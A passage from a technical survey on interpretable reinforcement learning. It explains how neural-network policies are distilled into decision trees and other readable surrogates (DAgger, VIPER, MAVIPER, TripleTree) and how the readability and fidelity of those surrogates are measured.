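1. Record the agent performing the task, and store each state with the agent's action.
2. Fit a surrogate to the stored data.
3. Let the surrogate perform the task, and record the states it reaches.
4. Ask the agent what it would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
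5. Fit a new surrogate to all the data collected so far, and go back to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the labels as corrections, because the expert in effect checks each of the learner's actions and supplies a better one where needed. At the junction, the first late-braking tree would bring the car to 8 metres at 7 m/s. The controller would label this state "brake hard", and the next tree would learn from that example.

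In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen. A person had to supply the steering labels, about 20,000 over the full 20 rounds.

Early surrogates can waste labels on nearly identical states. Mario, for example, often spent much of an early run stuck in one place. DAgger can therefore let the expert control some of the steps. When the expert's share halved with each round, Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, compared with 2,980 when the expert controlled only the first round. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

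DAgger's bound depends on u, the most reward that a single error can lose if the agent takes over immediately afterwards. In a run where the surrogate chooses the first few actions and the agent chooses the rest, moving the handover one step later changes the total reward only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u. Moving the handover from the start of a T-step run to the end takes T such changes. If the surrogate disagrees with the agent in a share ε of the states that the surrogate itself visits, it therefore loses at most uTε in reward compared with the agent.

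DAgger's repeated rounds are a way to find a surrogate with a small ε on its own states. With enough rounds, and a loss that meets certain mathematical conditions, at least one of its surrogates satisfies

J(π′) ≤ J(π) + uTε_N + O(1).

Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any allowed surrogate could achieve over the states from all N rounds, and O(1) is a term that doesn't grow with T. If the agent can recover from any single error within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If one wrong action can cause a crash that ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for plain imitation.

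Recording recoveries takes less work if you disturb the agent while it runs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* does this with a cart, which requires control of the cart but avoids refitting the tree repeatedly. However, random noise may not lead to the same states as the tree's own errors.

### VIPER: weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger gives equal weight to every disagreement between the tree and the agent. But a car on an open road can speed up or hold its speed with little effect on its return, while the same choice near an occupied junction may determine whether it crashes. The junction is a critical state, one in which a wrong action lowers the return much more than it does elsewhere. VIPER, Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, is designed to make the tree most accurate in critical states.

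It uses two quantities that many reinforcement-learning agents already estimate. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. V(s) is the expected return if it follows its usual policy from the start, so V(s) = Q(s, π(s)). VIPER gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all actions. This is how much return the agent would lose by replacing its usual action with the worst one available. Here are invented values for two states, in each of which the agent takes the action with the highest Q.

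| State | Q: brake hard | Q: hold speed | Q: accelerate hard | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 98 | 100 | 99 | 2 |
| Occupied junction | 95 | 40 | 5 | 90 |

The algorithm begins with the neural network in control and repeats the following steps N times:

1. Run the current policy for M episodes and record the states it visits. This is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that.
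2. Query the network for its action in each of these states, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training table at random from all the data, choosing each row with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Grow a tree on this table with CART.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation.

Suppose the data contain 1,000 rows like the open road and 20 like the junction. The junction rows make up only 2% of the data, but their total weight is 1,800, compared with 2,000 for the open road. They therefore make up about 47% of the resampled table, and CART gains much more from a test that correctly predicts braking at the junction. Resampling leaves CART unchanged, so any ordinary tree-growing program works.

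When a network outputs action probabilities but no Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability in place of Q. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards agents for keeping their choices varied, the two differ by the same amount for every action in a state, so the difference cancels out of the state's weight. A network trained in another way may be nearly certain of its action in a state where the choice matters little, and VIPER would then give that state too much weight.

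### What the theory covers

Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for Q-DAgger, which is DAgger with these weights in its loss. The proof rests on an exact relationship. In each state that the surrogate visits, calculate V(s) − Q(s, π′(s)), the return lost by taking the surrogate's action once and then following the agent. Added up over a run, the expected total is the difference between the agent's return and the surrogate's. With enough rounds, Q-DAgger very probably produces a surrogate that satisfies

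J(π′) ≤ J(π) + Tε_N + Õ(1),

where J is now the negative of the expected return, Õ(1) ignores logarithmic factors, and ε_N is the lowest average weighted error that any allowed surrogate could achieve. The factor u has gone, but its effect remains inside ε_N, because each error now counts in proportion to its state's weight. The improvement is that a surrogate which errs only where little is at stake has a small ε_N, whereas DAgger's bound multiplies every error by the cost of the worst one.

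This guarantee doesn't carry over to VIPER. The proof requires the loss to be convex in the surrogate's parameters, which means that the loss at a setting halfway between two others is never higher than the average of their losses. A tree's loss isn't convex, because moving a threshold slightly may change nothing, while moving it a little further may send a block of rows to a different leaf. Bastani and colleagues say that no known method gives trees the guarantee DAgger needs, and they call their use of CART a heuristic. A researcher therefore has to test a VIPER tree to find out how well it performs.

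### A policy that is wrong almost everywhere and nearly perfect

Bastani and colleagues use a small MDP to show why counting errors can be misleading. One version has 19 states in a row, numbered from −9 to 9. A run starts at state 0 and lasts at most 30 steps. Going down from state −8 leads to a reward of 30, reaching state 9 earns 29.5, and nothing else earns a reward. Choosing an action that isn't available in a state ends the run.

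The best policy goes left eight times and then down. Compare it with two surrogates that can each use only one action.

| Surrogate | Agreement with the best policy in the states it visits | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Always go right | 1 of 10 | 29.5 |

The surrogate that always goes left makes one error, at state −8, where it walks past the prize. The other surrogate differs from the best policy in every state from 0 to 8 but still gets almost the full prize.

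The loss V(s) − Q(s, π′(s)) ranks them correctly. Going left at state −8 loses 30. Going right at any state from 0 to 7 loses nothing, because an agent that then follows the best policy can still turn round and collect the prize in time. Going right at state 8 loses 0.5, because the run then ends with 29.5 instead of 30.

VIPER's weights, however, would get this example wrong, because they depend on the worst available action, whatever the surrogate does. In every state from −8 to 8, some action leads to a return of zero, such as trying to go down where there is no way down. All of these states therefore have a weight of 30, which amounts to counting errors again, and VIPER would select the surrogate that always goes left. Bastani and colleagues' theorem about this MDP still holds because it concerns the exact loss.

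The same weakness could matter at the junction. If accelerating there is disastrous, VIPER gives the state a high weight, but it penalises the tree as much for braking slightly too gently as for accelerating. The penalty ℓ(a, a′) that Bewley and colleagues built into their impurity measure distinguishes between large and small mistakes, but it penalises a given mistake equally on an open road and at a junction. A designer could combine VIPER's state weights with this penalty.

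### How much smaller the trees become

On Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with a version of DAgger that weights all errors equally. They grew trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score. A score of 0 means the player wins as many points as the opponent, and 21 is perfect.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
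| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The VIPER trees are between 4 and 27 times smaller than the DAgger trees. Bastani and colleagues think this is probably because VIPER concentrates on critical states, which is plausible for Pong, where most paddle movements don't matter while the ball is far away. Smaller trees are also faster to check. Testing how a tree responds to small changes in its input took under 3 seconds per state for the perfect VIPER tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the perfect DAgger tree. However, this comparison covers only one game, and a tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, which is still too many for most people to follow.

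The size of the tree needed depends heavily on the task. A single test with two leaves was enough to balance a pole while moving the cart to the right. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes to reach a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a HalfCheetah tree limited to 1,024 leaves fell much further short of its network, but the networks and the methods for growing the trees also differed.

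*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a rival method, describes VIPER as limited to low-dimensional settings and says it doesn't scale well to continuous control. The HalfCheetah result suggests the narrower criticism that VIPER's tree can control the robot nearly as well as the network does but is impossible for a person to read.

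### When the tree has to be small

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, measured how much return VIPER loses when the tree must be small enough to read. Their program, OMDT, takes a complete description of an MDP and searches for the tree of a given size with the highest return, without imitating another policy. They compared its trees with VIPER's in 13 small environments, limiting both to a depth of three (at most eight leaves). They scaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1.

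With two hours to search, OMDT matched or beat VIPER in 11 environments. One of the largest gaps was in a version of FrozenLake, where a player must cross a slippery 12-by-12 grid without falling into a hole. VIPER scored 0.19 and OMDT 0.68. VIPER did better at noughts and crosses, 0.80 to 0.43, because OMDT needed more time to search such a large set of states.

On FrozenLake, VIPER imitated a policy that often crosses the right side of the grid. VIPER's tree used some of its eight leaves to copy the policy's actions there, even though the tree itself rarely went that way, and the remaining leaves were too few to avoid the holes on the left. This probably happened partly because VIPER keeps its first batch of data, which comes from the original policy, in the training data for every later round.

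Vos and Verwer point out that imitation reaches the best performance in theory only if the surrogate can express everything the original policy does, and an eight-leaf tree usually can't. Querying and weighting can improve the training data, but they don't increase what a tree of that size can express.

The leaves covering the right-hand side of the grid were wasted if the tree is meant to replace the original policy, but a tree meant to explain that policy needs them, because the policy often visits that side.

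### Several agents at once

When vehicles, drones or game players act together, the best action for one depends on what the others do. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapts VIPER to teams. The paper's simpler algorithm, IVIPER, fits one agent's tree at a time while the others keep their neural networks. This works well when only one agent needs a tree, but if the whole team switches to small trees, each agent has to cooperate with partners that behave differently from those in its training data.

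MAVIPER grows the trees together. All the current trees play at once to collect data, and the algorithm then adds one level to each agent's tree in turn. Before choosing a new test, it predicts what each agent's finished tree will do in every row. It discards rows in which it expects too few trees to match their networks, since one agent's correct action may be of little use if its partners choose the wrong ones.

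MAVIPER also changes the weights. For agent i, the weight of a state x is

wᵢ(x) = E[Qᵢ(x, πᵢ(x), a₋ᵢ) − min Qᵢ(x, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)],

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of the other agents, the minimum is over agent i's own actions, and E averages over what the others might do. A state gets a high weight if agent i's choice matters across many possible actions by its partners, not just the ones their networks would take.

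In one test game, two defenders protect two targets from an adversary that doesn't know which target is real, and they succeed by covering both. Milani and colleagues used trees of depth four and varied the adversary. MAVIPER's defenders succeeded 44 percentage points more often than IVIPER's. Each MAVIPER defender's tree mostly tested the position of a different target. Both IVIPER trees relied mainly on the real target, which left the other uncovered and made the real one easier for the adversary to guess.

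The original networks may not have divided the targets between them as the trees do. MAVIPER discards rows according to how well the trees will work together, so the algorithm itself could have produced the division. Milani and colleagues wanted to use the trees in place of the networks, so they measured how well the trees performed, not how often the trees agreed with the networks.

The more complex training methods didn't always help. For the adversary, a tree trained on recordings alone did about as well as the others. When three agents had to spread out over three targets, teams of IVIPER trees beat teams of plain imitation trees at a depth of two but not at four or six.

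### Using value without new queries

Two studies from 2026 use value information but train only on data recorded from the original agent. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Norther, a 370-megawatt wind farm off the Belgian coast. Every minute, a neural network sets how far the farm's output should depart from the promised amount. Every 15 minutes, the farm receives or pays money depending on whether the departure helped balance the grid.

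They copied the network with an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate curves for single features and heat maps for pairs of features. Its training minimises

(1/M) Σᵢ ω(gᵢ)(aᵢ − âᵢ)²,

where M is the number of recorded decisions, aᵢ is the network's action, âᵢ is the copy's, gᵢ is the return from that 15-minute period, and ω turns returns into weights. High returns alone would be a poor guide, because in some periods every controller makes money and in others none does. Bruninx and colleagues therefore based the weights on how much more the network earned than a simple controller that reacts to price thresholds.

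The weighted and unweighted copies fitted the network's actions equally well, each explaining 57% of the variation in those actions. But weighting reduced the average cost from €0.63 to €0.58 per megawatt of capacity per period, or almost 8%. This would save this farm roughly €650,000 a year. The result comes from one simulated six-month test period, so some of the difference may be luck.

Bruninx and colleagues also copied the network with decision trees of depth two and three. These fitted less well and cost more, at €1.21 and €0.75. But they were trained without the weights, so the study doesn't show whether weighting would have helped.

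Deproost and colleagues divide the state space into regions, each with its own linear formula, and use Q-values to decide where to add regions. They first fit one formula to all the recorded states. Then, for states far from the centre of its region, they use the original network's value estimates to calculate the Q-value of the formula's action. They cluster the states with the lowest Q-values, add a region at the centre of each cluster, and fit the formulas again.

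They compared this with placing new regions at random. Random placement led to about 152 regions for the lunar lander and 364 for the two-legged robot, while placing them by value led to 56 and 117. The smaller set earned slightly less for the lander (155 compared with 161) but more for the robot (226 compared with 195).

A low Q-value doesn't always mean the formula chose a bad action. If a lander is already certain to crash, every action has a low value, and the algorithm may add regions where no formula could help. Using V(s) − Q(s, π′(s)) instead would pick out states where the formula's action leads to a lower return than the network's.

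### What a passive observer can use

A roadside observer who only sees positions, speeds and accelerations can use plain imitation, but each of the other methods requires something more.

| Method | Queries the agent in new states | Runs the surrogate on the task during training | Needs information about value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | No | No | No |
| DAgger | Yes | Yes | No |
| VIPER | Yes | Yes | The agent's Q-values or action probabilities |
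| MAVIPER | Yes, every agent | Yes, all the trees together | Q-values for combinations of actions |
| Return-weighted copying (Bruninx and colleagues) | No | No | The return from each recorded period |
| Value-placed regions (Deproost and colleagues) | No | No | The agent's Q-values |

Q-values are usually harder to get than answers to queries. An engineer with a manufacturer's controller on a test bench can query it, but a conventional controller may not contain any estimate of future reward. She could estimate Q-values by simulating what happens after each action, if she had a good simulator and knew what to count as reward.

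Return-weighted copying has the fewest requirements. A passive observer could use it by scoring the recording, for example giving each car a point per metre travelled and a large penalty for a collision. The weights would then reflect the observer's idea of good driving, which may differ from the manufacturer's.

### Performing well or copying exactly

All these weights direct the surrogate's limited number of leaves towards states that affect the return, so the tree can differ freely from the agent where little is at stake. This is fine if the tree is meant to replace the agent, but it may make the tree a worse explanation, because harmless habits can show which features the agent responds to. For example, if a car slows slightly whenever a cyclist is nearby, even when there is no danger, that is good evidence that the controller detects cyclists. Weighting by value could remove this habit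 from the tree.

More seriously, VIPER's weighting can hide an agent's mistakes. Suppose a car is approaching an occupied junction, where braking hard has an expected return of 95, and holding speed or accelerating leads to a crash and a return of 5. A faulty controller holds its speed, so V(s) and the lowest Q-value are both 5, and the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a) is zero. VIPER therefore never draws this row for its training table, and the tree may well brake. If it does, an auditor who reads the tree would conclude that the controller is safe at junctions.

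This calculation assumes that the Q-values are accurate. Some agents, including the network that Bastani and colleagues used for Pong, choose the action with the highest Q-value by their own estimates. When such an agent makes a faulty decision, the decision's weight is zero only if all the estimates are equal, but it depends on the same wrong estimates that caused the fault. Return-weighted copying has a similar bias. Bruninx and colleagues gave the least weight to decisions from periods in which the network did worst compared with the simple controller, which are probably the periods an operator would most want explained.

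An auditor can weight each state by max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), which keeps the emphasis on critical states without hiding the agent's mistakes. This weight measures how much the choice of action matters in a state, whichever action the agent chooses. For the faulty car, the weight is 90, so the row stays in the table, labeled with the controller's actual action. The Q-values would have to come from a source other than the controller's own estimates, such as a simulator.

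## What people can read from a tree

Someone studying a controller often has a question about one decision, such as why the car braked just before the junction. Bewley and Lawry use TripleTree, a modified version of CART, to get three kinds of answer from a single tree. They demonstrate all three on a much simpler road than the one with the junctions.

Bewley and Lawry's car drives back and forth on a straight road with a wall at each end. Its position runs from 0 at the left wall to 3 at the right wall, and its speed runs from −0.1 to 0.1, positive when it moves right. At each step the controller raises or lowers the speed by 0.001, and the car earns a reward proportional to how fast it is going in either direction. Hitting a wall ends the episode, with a reward or penalty that depends on the wall. They computed a controller for each of four versions of these rewards, recorded 10,000 time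 steps of each controller, and grew trees of up to 200 leaves.

### Three explanations of one action

A factual explanation lists the conditions that led to the action. In one example, a car's action is +0.001 because its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045. These four numbers are the edges of the leaf's box. The action may stay the same when the car leaves the box, because a neighbouring leaf can predict the same action.

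A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the state that would have led to a different action. For the same state, the action would have been −0.001 if the speed had been at least 0.045. To find this change, the program checks every leaf that predicts −0.001 and finds the point in its box closest to the current state. It keeps the points that change the fewest features and picks the nearest, with each feature divided by its range so that speeds and positions are comparable.

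The order of those two steps matters. Suppose the car is at position 1.2 with a speed of 0.03. Raising the speed to 0.045 changes it by 7.5% of the speed range. Another leaf, which predicts −0.001, begins at position 1.35 and speed 0.032. Reaching it takes 5% of the position range and 1% of the speed range, which is a shorter distance overall. The program still chooses the first change because it involves only one feature. This keeps explanations short, but it can hide that the car was closer to a different boundary.

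A temporal explanation gives the reason the action changed between one observation and the next. In the road example, the action changed from +0.001 to −0.001 because the position reached 1.48. The counterfactual for the earlier state involves speed instead. Both can be right, because a higher speed was the smallest change that would have altered the action in the earlier state, but the car actually reached the new action by moving along the road.

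Bewley and Lawry therefore needed a separate method for temporal explanations. It looks for the smallest change from the earlier state that meets an extra condition. Every leaf that touches the box with the changed state and the later state at opposite corners must predict the new action. Without this condition, the explanation could give thresholds that the car had already passed while the tree still predicted the old action. They have implemented the method only for states with two features.

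All three explanations describe the tree, and the controller may behave differently. An engineer with query access can test the counterfactual by querying the controller at position 1.2 and speed 0.05. If it outputs +0.001, the explanation is wrong about the controller.

### What a tree of actions leaves out

One of the road controllers accelerates to the right in a small, isolated region of states. A tree that predicts only actions would show this region but not why it exists. Bewley and Lawry explain that a crash into the right wall is already unavoidable there, so the controller speeds up to collect more reward before the impact. To work this out, a reader needs to know where the car goes next and how much reward it will receive. An ordinary surrogate tree contains neither, because CART does not use the rewards or the order of the rows.

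Each TripleTree leaf predicts the agent's action, the value, and the average change in the state over one time step, Dₜ = Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ. The value is the average discounted return the agent went on to collect from the states in that leaf. For the car, the change in state is how much its position and speed change in a step.

A test that separates the actions well may do little to separate the values, so the algorithm scores each test on all three:

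Q\* = θ_A · ΔI_A / I_A(root) + θ_V · ΔI_V / I_V(root) + θ_D · ΔI_D / I_D(root).

ΔI is the drop in impurity from the test, and the subscripts A, V and D stand for action, value and change of state. Value impurity is the variance of the returns that followed the states in a node. The impurity for changes of state is the sum of the variances of the features' changes, each divided by its standard deviation. Dividing each drop by the impurity at the root puts the three on the same scale, and the weights θ set their importance. With θ = [1, 0, 0], the tree has the same tests as an ordinary policy tree.

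Suppose one test removes 30% of the root's action impurity, 5% of its value impurity and 10% of its change-of-state impurity, while a second test removes 20%, 10% and 50%. If only actions count, the first test scores higher, 0.30 to 0.20. If all three impurities have a weight of one third, the second scores higher, about 0.27 to 0.15.

Bewley and Lawry compared different weights on the four road controllers. As expected, each kind of prediction was most accurate when it had all the weight. Equal weights gave almost the same final accuracy for actions and changes of state, but noticeably worse predictions of value. A tree grown only to predict changes of state also predicted actions well, because the controller's action is the change in speed. Bewley and Lawry then tried 21 sets of weights and chose [0.2, 0.6, 0.2], which limited the error of the worst of the three predictions.

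Equal weights worsened predictions of actions and changes of state most in trees of about 50 to 100 leaves, and had almost no effect on them in larger trees. This is a problem for human readers, who want small trees. A reader who only needs to predict the agent's next action is better off with a tree grown for that purpose.

### Following the agent from leaf to leaf

TripleTree also records how the agent moves between leaves. A visit to a leaf is an unbroken run of observations in it. For leaves L and L′, the transition probability is

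P_L(L′) = (visits to L that end with a move to L′) / (all visits to L).

Suppose the car visits a leaf 20 times. It moves to a second leaf after 15 of those visits and to a third after 4, and the remaining visit ends in a collision. The probabilities of these outcomes are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Counting visits instead of time steps means that a long stay in the leaf counts only once. The tree also stores the average length of the visits that lead to each destination.

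A program can find the most likely route from one leaf to another by multiplying these probabilities along each possible route. It then draws a path through the leaves on that route, bending it to match the predicted changes of state. People can use this path to study how the agent would get from one situation to another, even if the recording never shows that journey.

The multiplication assumes that the agent's next leaf depends only on its current one. Suppose cars that enter a leaf slowly always turn back, while cars that enter it fast always hit the wall. The transition probabilities mix the two groups, so the program could draw a route in which a slow car hits the wall. Smaller leaves reduce this problem but make the tree longer. If the program finds no route to a collision, the recording contains no chain of transitions that leads to one, but the agent might still crash in a situation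 that isn't in the recording.

### A lander that favours one side

For a harder test, Bewley and Lawry studied a neural network that lands a simulated spacecraft, the highest-scoring network for this task in a public collection. The spacecraft's state has eight features: horizontal and vertical position and speed, tilt, rate of rotation, and whether each leg is touching the ground. The network controls a main engine and a side engine.

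They recorded 100,000 observations, grew a tree of up to 1,000 leaves with equal weights, and chose the 450-leaf version based on its errors on separate validation data. Its predictions were less accurate than on the road, especially for changes of state.

With eight state features, each leaf of the tree is an eight-dimensional box, which can't be drawn directly. Two-dimensional maps instead show the tree along two features at a time. One kind averages over the other six features, giving more weight to leaves with more observations. Another holds the other six at fixed values and shows a slice through the tree.

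The landing task is symmetric, so a good policy should do equally well from either side. The maps showed that this network collected more reward when it approached from the left. Paths drawn from the transition probabilities were wider from the right, and some missed the landing zone. The lander then had to shuffle along the ground to reach the zone, and Bewley and Lawry identify this shuffling as a major source of lost reward. The network also returned directly to upright from a tilt to the left but tended to overshoot from a tilt to the right, which they describe as a classic sign of a poorly tuned controller.

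Nobody could have inferred this from the network's high score. A tree that predicts actions might have shown that the engines fire differently on the two sides, but not that the difference reduces the reward.

The difference in reward is fairly solid evidence, because the value predictions are averages of rewards that the network actually received. The missed landings and the overshooting come partly from paths that the program constructed, so they need checking, for example by starting the network in pairs of mirror-image positions and comparing the landings. Someone who already suspected the asymmetry could also have found it without a tree, by averaging the recorded rewards for each side, but the maps can reveal it to someone who didn't suspect it.

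### Testing whether people can follow a tree

Bewley and Lawry interpreted the maps themselves, so their study doesn't show whether other people can use such a tree. In two more recent studies, participants saw a tree and some game states from Ms. Pac-Man and had to work out which action the tree would output. Qian and Zhao (2026) recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning for *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. Qian and colleagues recruited 50 people for their ReShap study. Both teams asked four questions, timed the answers, and then had participants rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

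Qian and Zhao built their tree from only 36 states. To choose them, they calculated how much each of 16 features contributed to the network's choice in each recorded state. They sorted these results into nine clusters, one for each action in the game, and picked a state near the boundary between each pair of clusters. They then labelled these states with the actions the network chose and fitted the tree to them.

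In an example of how to follow the tree, the first test is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. If it is, the next test is whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, and then whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. If all three answers are yes, the tree chooses action 7. One of the four questions in the ReShap study gives 6,892.513 for feature 12, 765.015 for feature 4 and 6,187.522 for feature 2. These values pass all three tests, so the answer would be action 7. A participant can get this right without knowing what the features measure or what action 7 does.

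The main text of each paper describes how the researchers measured accuracy, response time and trust, but gives no numbers. Qian and colleagues chart the distributions of answers, times and ratings in an appendix. Both papers conclude that the method preserves human comprehension and trust, which is hard to assess without the averages. Neither study asked participants to do the same task with another kind of model, so even high accuracy would not show whether a tree is easier to follow than, say, a short formula.

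It's also unclear which tree the 50 participants saw. Qian and colleagues say they based the questions on ReShap's Ms. Pac-Man tree, but that tree's first test uses feature 13, and the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. The earlier tree in Qian and Zhao's example uses those features, with values on the same scale. If the participants saw the earlier tree, we can't tell from their answers whether people can follow ReShap's trees, which the researchers fitted to every recorded state instead of a few dozen. ReShap's printed trees also stop after three tests for readability, while the agreement and return scores come from the full trees.

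In both studies, an answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's action, whatever the network would have done. The scores therefore measure how well participants followed the tree rather than how well they understood the agent. If a tree agrees with its network in 80% of states, a participant who follows the tree perfectly will still mispredict the network's action in the other 20%.

A better experiment would have two groups watch the network play and give only one group the tree. Both groups would then predict what the network does in new situations, including some where it plays badly. If the group with the tree predicted better, they would have learned something about the network from it. The researchers could also ask participants when they expect the tree to be wrong, since people who overlook its mistakes may trust the network too much.

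Pace and colleagues asked clinicians for their opinions. Asking people to predict actions is still better, because researchers can check the answers.

### Measuring readability without readers

Both Ms. Pac-Man studies cite *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* as the source of their prediction task, although that paper has no human participants. Hector Kohler and four colleagues wrote it because they wanted measurements that a computer could make for thousands of policies. Human studies are expensive, and their results depend on who takes part.

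They start from simulatability, which is how easily a person could carry out a policy's calculations by hand. Following the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, they divide it into two parts. The first is how hard it is to work out the action for a single state, which they measure by how long a computer takes to do it. The second is how hard it is to read the whole policy, which they measure by the program's size in bytes. A large tree can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because each decision uses only one path through the tree.

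A computer can run a big neural network quickly by doing many calculations at once, which a person can't do. The researchers therefore "unfold" each policy by rewriting it as a plain Python program that does one operation after another. For the car that has to rock its way out of a valley, a linear policy becomes three formulas, where p is position and v is velocity:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
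- don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The policy chooses the action with the highest total. At p = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the totals are about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so it pushes right. If the car is moving left, with v = −0.01, the totals are about 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. Each decision requires six multiplications, while a small tree would need only a few comparisons.

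The researchers produced roughly 40,000 policies for 16 tasks by imitating existing neural networks. These were linear policies, ordinary and oblique trees, and small neural networks. Before unfolding, policies of the same type had almost the same scores even when their sizes differed greatly. This conflicts with earlier research in which people found some sizes easier to understand than others. After unfolding, trees took less time per decision than neural networks, but a neural network could be shorter to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

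They then compared readability with return and found that no type of policy offered the best trade-off on every task. A small neural network did best on the lunar lander and a tree did best on Pong, whichever measure of readability they used. None of their policies could solve Seaquest, which has 180 state variables. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how long a decision took.

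These measurements make it easy to compare many policies, but they are only proxies for human effort. For a computer, multiplying by 30.830 is about as easy as comparing two numbers, but for most people it is harder. The measures also ignore what the features mean. Replacing "s[0]" with "position" would make a program easier to read, but its score would get worse because the file would be larger. To support the measures, the researchers showed that the measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, but they didn't ask anyone to read the programs.

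### When a tree becomes too large to read

Judging by the two measures, the size limit seems to depend on what the reader wants to know. In a balanced tree, where every path has the same length, doubling the number of leaves adds one test to each decision but more than doubles the work of reading all the rules.

| Leaves | Tests to explain one decision | Conditions in all the rules together |
|---|---|---|
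| 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 32 | 5 | 160 |
| 128 | 7 | 896 |
| 512 | 9 | 4,608 |

Real trees are often unbalanced, so some of their paths are longer than those in a balanced tree with the same number of leaves. But when a path tests the same feature several times, a factual explanation can combine those tests into one range. TripleTree's road example has only two features, so an explanation needs at most four numbers, a lower and an upper bound for each feature, even with 200 leaves.

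No study described here establishes how many leaves a tree can have before people stop understanding it. Each of the Ms. Pac-Man studies tested a single tree, and Kohler and his colleagues measured programs rather than people. Lipton has argued that a very deep tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network. A reasonable guess is that a patient person could read a whole tree with a few dozen leaves if its features have familiar names. Someone could still follow a single decision in a much larger tree, such as VIPER's 385-leaf Pong player.

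Some safety questions, such as whether the tree ever predicts acceleration towards an occupied junction, require an engineer to consider every leaf rather than follow one decision. She can check eight leaves by eye, but with 450 she needs a program to list the leaves that predict acceleration and whose boxes include an occupied junction. She can then read only those.

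## Measuring how closely the tree matches the agent

Suppose the engineer searches the tree and finds no leaf that predicts acceleration towards an occupied junction. Whether the controller also never accelerates there depends on how closely the tree matches it, and the usual ways of measuring this can give conflicting answers.

### Five measures and what they miss

Most studies report agreement on the agent's own states. Researchers let the agent run, set aside N recorded states that the tree hasn't learned from, and calculate

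(1/N) Σₜ 1[π′(sₜ) = π(sₜ)],

where π is the agent's policy and π′ is the tree's. The term after the sum counts as 1 if both choose the same action and 0 if they don't.

Common situations dominate the average agreement between the tree and the agent. Suppose a controller holds its speed in 9,500 of 10,000 recorded states and brakes in the other 500. A tree with 97.5% agreement disagrees in 250 states. If those are all braking states, the tree misses half of the controller's braking. A single-leaf tree that always predicts "hold speed" would already score 95%, so the larger tree makes only half as many errors. Reporting agreement separately for each action would reveal the problem.

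Held-out recordings don't reveal distribution shift, so researchers can also let the tree drive and, as in DAgger, query the agent in each state the tree reaches. Agreement on these states can be misleading too. For example, the tree may get the car stuck behind a parked lorry that the agent would have avoided. In that position the agent may also choose to wait, so the two agree at every remaining step.

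Return measures how well the tree does the task, but average return can hide rare failures. A policy that earns 100 in each of 100 runs has the same average return as one that earns 102 in 99 runs and crashes in the other, scoring −98. The failure rate, the share of runs that end in a crash or another defined failure, is 0% for the first policy and 1% for the second.

None of these measures shows whether the tree and the agent base their actions on the same state features. To test that, researchers can change one part of a state, for example by removing the other vehicle, and compare how their actions change.

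| Measure | How to obtain it | What it can miss | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the agent's states | Compare actions on held-out recordings | Errors in states that only the tree reaches | Explanation |
| Agreement on the tree's states | Run the tree and query the agent | Behaviour in states the tree never reaches | Finding where a replacement departs from the agent |
| Return | Run both and compare average rewards | Different behaviour that earns the same reward | Replacement |
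| Failure rate | Count the runs that fail | Near misses, and failures too rare to occur in the test | Replacement |
| Agreement on reasons | Change part of a state and compare responses | Parts of the state that nobody changes | Explanation |

Agreement with the agent and return can rank the same two surrogates in opposite orders. This happened in the 19-state example of Bastani and colleagues, where a policy that almost never agreed with the best policy earned nearly the same return.

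Papers that report "fidelity" don't all mean agreement. Qian and colleagues cite *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) for the idea that fidelity measures how well a surrogate covers the original policy, but that paper doesn't fit a surrogate policy. Its program, REACT, searches for starting positions from which an agent behaves in varied ways, so that a person can learn about the agent by watching about ten runs. The "surrogate" in the title is a formula used in place of human judgement of how informative the runs are.

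Their fidelity score measures how far the returns of those runs lie from the average, with more weight on longer runs. Two equally long runs with returns of 10 and 50 score 20, and two runs with returns of 50 score 0. A partly trained simulated robot arm scored about 1.5 from random starting positions. Once it reached its target reliably, it scored about 0.17 because its runs were so similar. These scores can't be compared with percentages of matching actions.

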